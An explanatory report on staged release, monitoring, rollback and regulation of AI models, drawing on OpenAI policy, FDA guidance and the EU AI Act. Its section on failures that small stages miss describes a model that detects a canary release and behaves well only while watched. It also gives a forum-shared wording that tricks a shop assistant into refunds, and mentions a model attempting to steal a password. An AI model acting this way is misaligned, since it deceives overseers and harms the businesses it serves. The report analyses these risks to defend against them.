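OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides a model's development and use into research, use by employees, and release to outsiders. The company reviews the model and its safeguards before moving to the next stage. Its Safety Advisory Group may examine these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

OpenAI changes its protections between stages. During research, it is less sure how a model will behave, so it relies heavily on isolation and trains its most advanced models without live internet access. Employees can then use the model with the internet and company systems. This greatly expands the model's access before the public uses it, so safety depends more on the model's own behaviour.

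EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI tests whether a model behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions before employees use it. Before public release, the company runs more safety tests and examines the alerts from internal use. Outside organisations also test its most capable models.

OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt the job. The output also stops if the control system becomes unavailable. But the 35 seconds don't include the time it takes to notice the problem, which may be much longer.

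The reviews are useful only if a bad result can stop a model. OpenAI does sometimes stop one before public release, as it did when it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. Its alerts from internal use would be a stronger check if the company decided in advance how many alerts, and how serious, would prevent a release.

### Change control plans for medical AI

In the United States, makers of medical AI can agree the conditions for some changes with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making them. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how. In the plan, the maker lists the changes it expects to make, states how it will test each one and what result it will require, and assesses the benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan together with the device, the maker can carry out those changes without applying again.

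A company that sells software for finding pneumonia in chest X-rays might plan to retrain it for a new type of scanner. According to Mondaq's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices*, the rules cover what should trigger retraining, test sets the maker keeps separate, and checks that performance doesn't fall elsewhere. They also cover updates, monitoring and the conditions for rollback.

The December 2024 edition of the FDA's guidance calls for held-out test data that are independent of both the training data and the "tuning data", which a maker uses to compare a small number of trained models. The test data should generally come from different sites, such as other hospitals.

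A plan lets the maker quickly repair failures it anticipated, but it helps less with unexpected ones. If the plan doesn't include the necessary repair, or the maker can't follow the agreed method, the maker will probably need a new application, so the FDA can examine the failure before the device returns. Departing from the plan can make the device illegal to sell, and the FDA can seek its seizure or a court order.

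These plans are also harder to write for devices that accept open-ended inputs. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI that imposes no new rules. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency considers it impractical to test every possible input. The agency suggests testing a device's general competence first, then confirming its performance with evidence that could range from past patient data and shadow running to a clinical study.

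The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release and rely more on monitoring afterwards, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). Patients could get useful devices sooner, but they would also be exposed to more faults that are found only after release.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act places its most detailed duties on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, though these duties have not yet taken effect. A provider that has reason to think such a system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and inform the businesses that use it. After a serious incident, the provider must also investigate and report to the authorities, normally within 15 days. Before informing them, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation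 of the cause. A provider that wants to retrain immediately should therefore preserve the faulty version.

The corrected system needs a new conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements, if the provider has made a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn in use, changes that the provider planned and documented in the original assessment are not substantial modifications. Retraining after an unexpected failure is more likely to count as one than a planned update.

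The Act requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds set in advance. But it doesn't require a canary release or any other staged release, and for most high-risk uses the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. A provider could therefore meet the Act's requirements and return a corrected system to all its customers at once.

Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have separate duties to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures. The European Commission can ask them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

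### Failures that small stages don't reveal

A model that recognised a canary release from closer monitoring or special instructions could deliberately behave well during it and badly afterwards. A clean canary release would then provide no evidence against the deception. The developer can make the canary release harder to recognise by giving the model the same instructions, tools and visible monitoring as in full service, and should keep the monitoring in place after full release. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI advises developers to track whether models recognise tests during training, and to set limits beyond which they won't proceed.

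Some failures appear only when many people use the new version, even if the model doesn't intend this. Suppose a customer finds a wording that makes a shop's AI assistant issue an undeserved refund, and posts it on a bargain-hunters' forum. During a 1% canary release, the wording will fail for 99 out of 100 readers, who will probably assume the customer made it up. After full release, it will work for everyone. The shop could reveal such failures earlier by giving the new version to all its customers in one small country, so that they can copy each other's tricks.

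### Harms too severe to learn from

For some harms, even one failure is too many, so waiting for one in service would defeat the purpose of the stages. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before the company deploys a model with High capability in areas such as biology or cybersecurity.

Any assessment before release may be wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, give the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples. Strigini (2025) shows that a 10% doubt about an assessment can account for nearly all of the estimated risk, much as Littlewood and colleagues showed for replaced systems.

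Developers can reduce this problem by counting warning signs instead of harm. If the monitor blocks an attempt to steal a password, the developer can treat the attempt as a failure and roll the model back, even though nobody was harmed. This works only for harms with visible warning signs. A model that gives one dangerous answer to a skilled attacker may have shown none beforehand.

### Commercial pressure to advance

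Each stage delays income, and a competitor may be moving faster. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI said its pause in training and evaluation hurt its competitive position, and that it did not know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. OpenAI argues that common standards would let companies take more precautions without falling behind, but its proposal leaves open how to enforce them.

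ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes a lawsuit in which California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, accuses OpenAI of a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. No court has ruled on the accusation yet, but it shows why the people responsible for meeting a launch date should not decide whether a model advances. A developer can write down the conditions for advancing before it sees any results, and give someone outside the product team the power to stop the release. Publishing the conditions would let outsiders see whether the company later relaxed them.

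### Open weights

A developer cannot roll back a model once people have downloaded its weights. They may keep the old version after the developer publishes a repaired one, and they can remove the filters or retrain either version. A staged return therefore has to happen before the developer publishes the weights.

The developer could first offer the model only through its own servers, where it can still monitor the model and withdraw it. A clean record there would be some evidence that the model behaves well for ordinary users, but much weaker evidence about what people could do with a downloaded copy. Before releasing the weights, the developer would therefore also need to test the model without its filters and after attempts to train away its refusals. If the remaining risk would be acceptable only while the developer can withdraw the model, the developer should keep the weights private.
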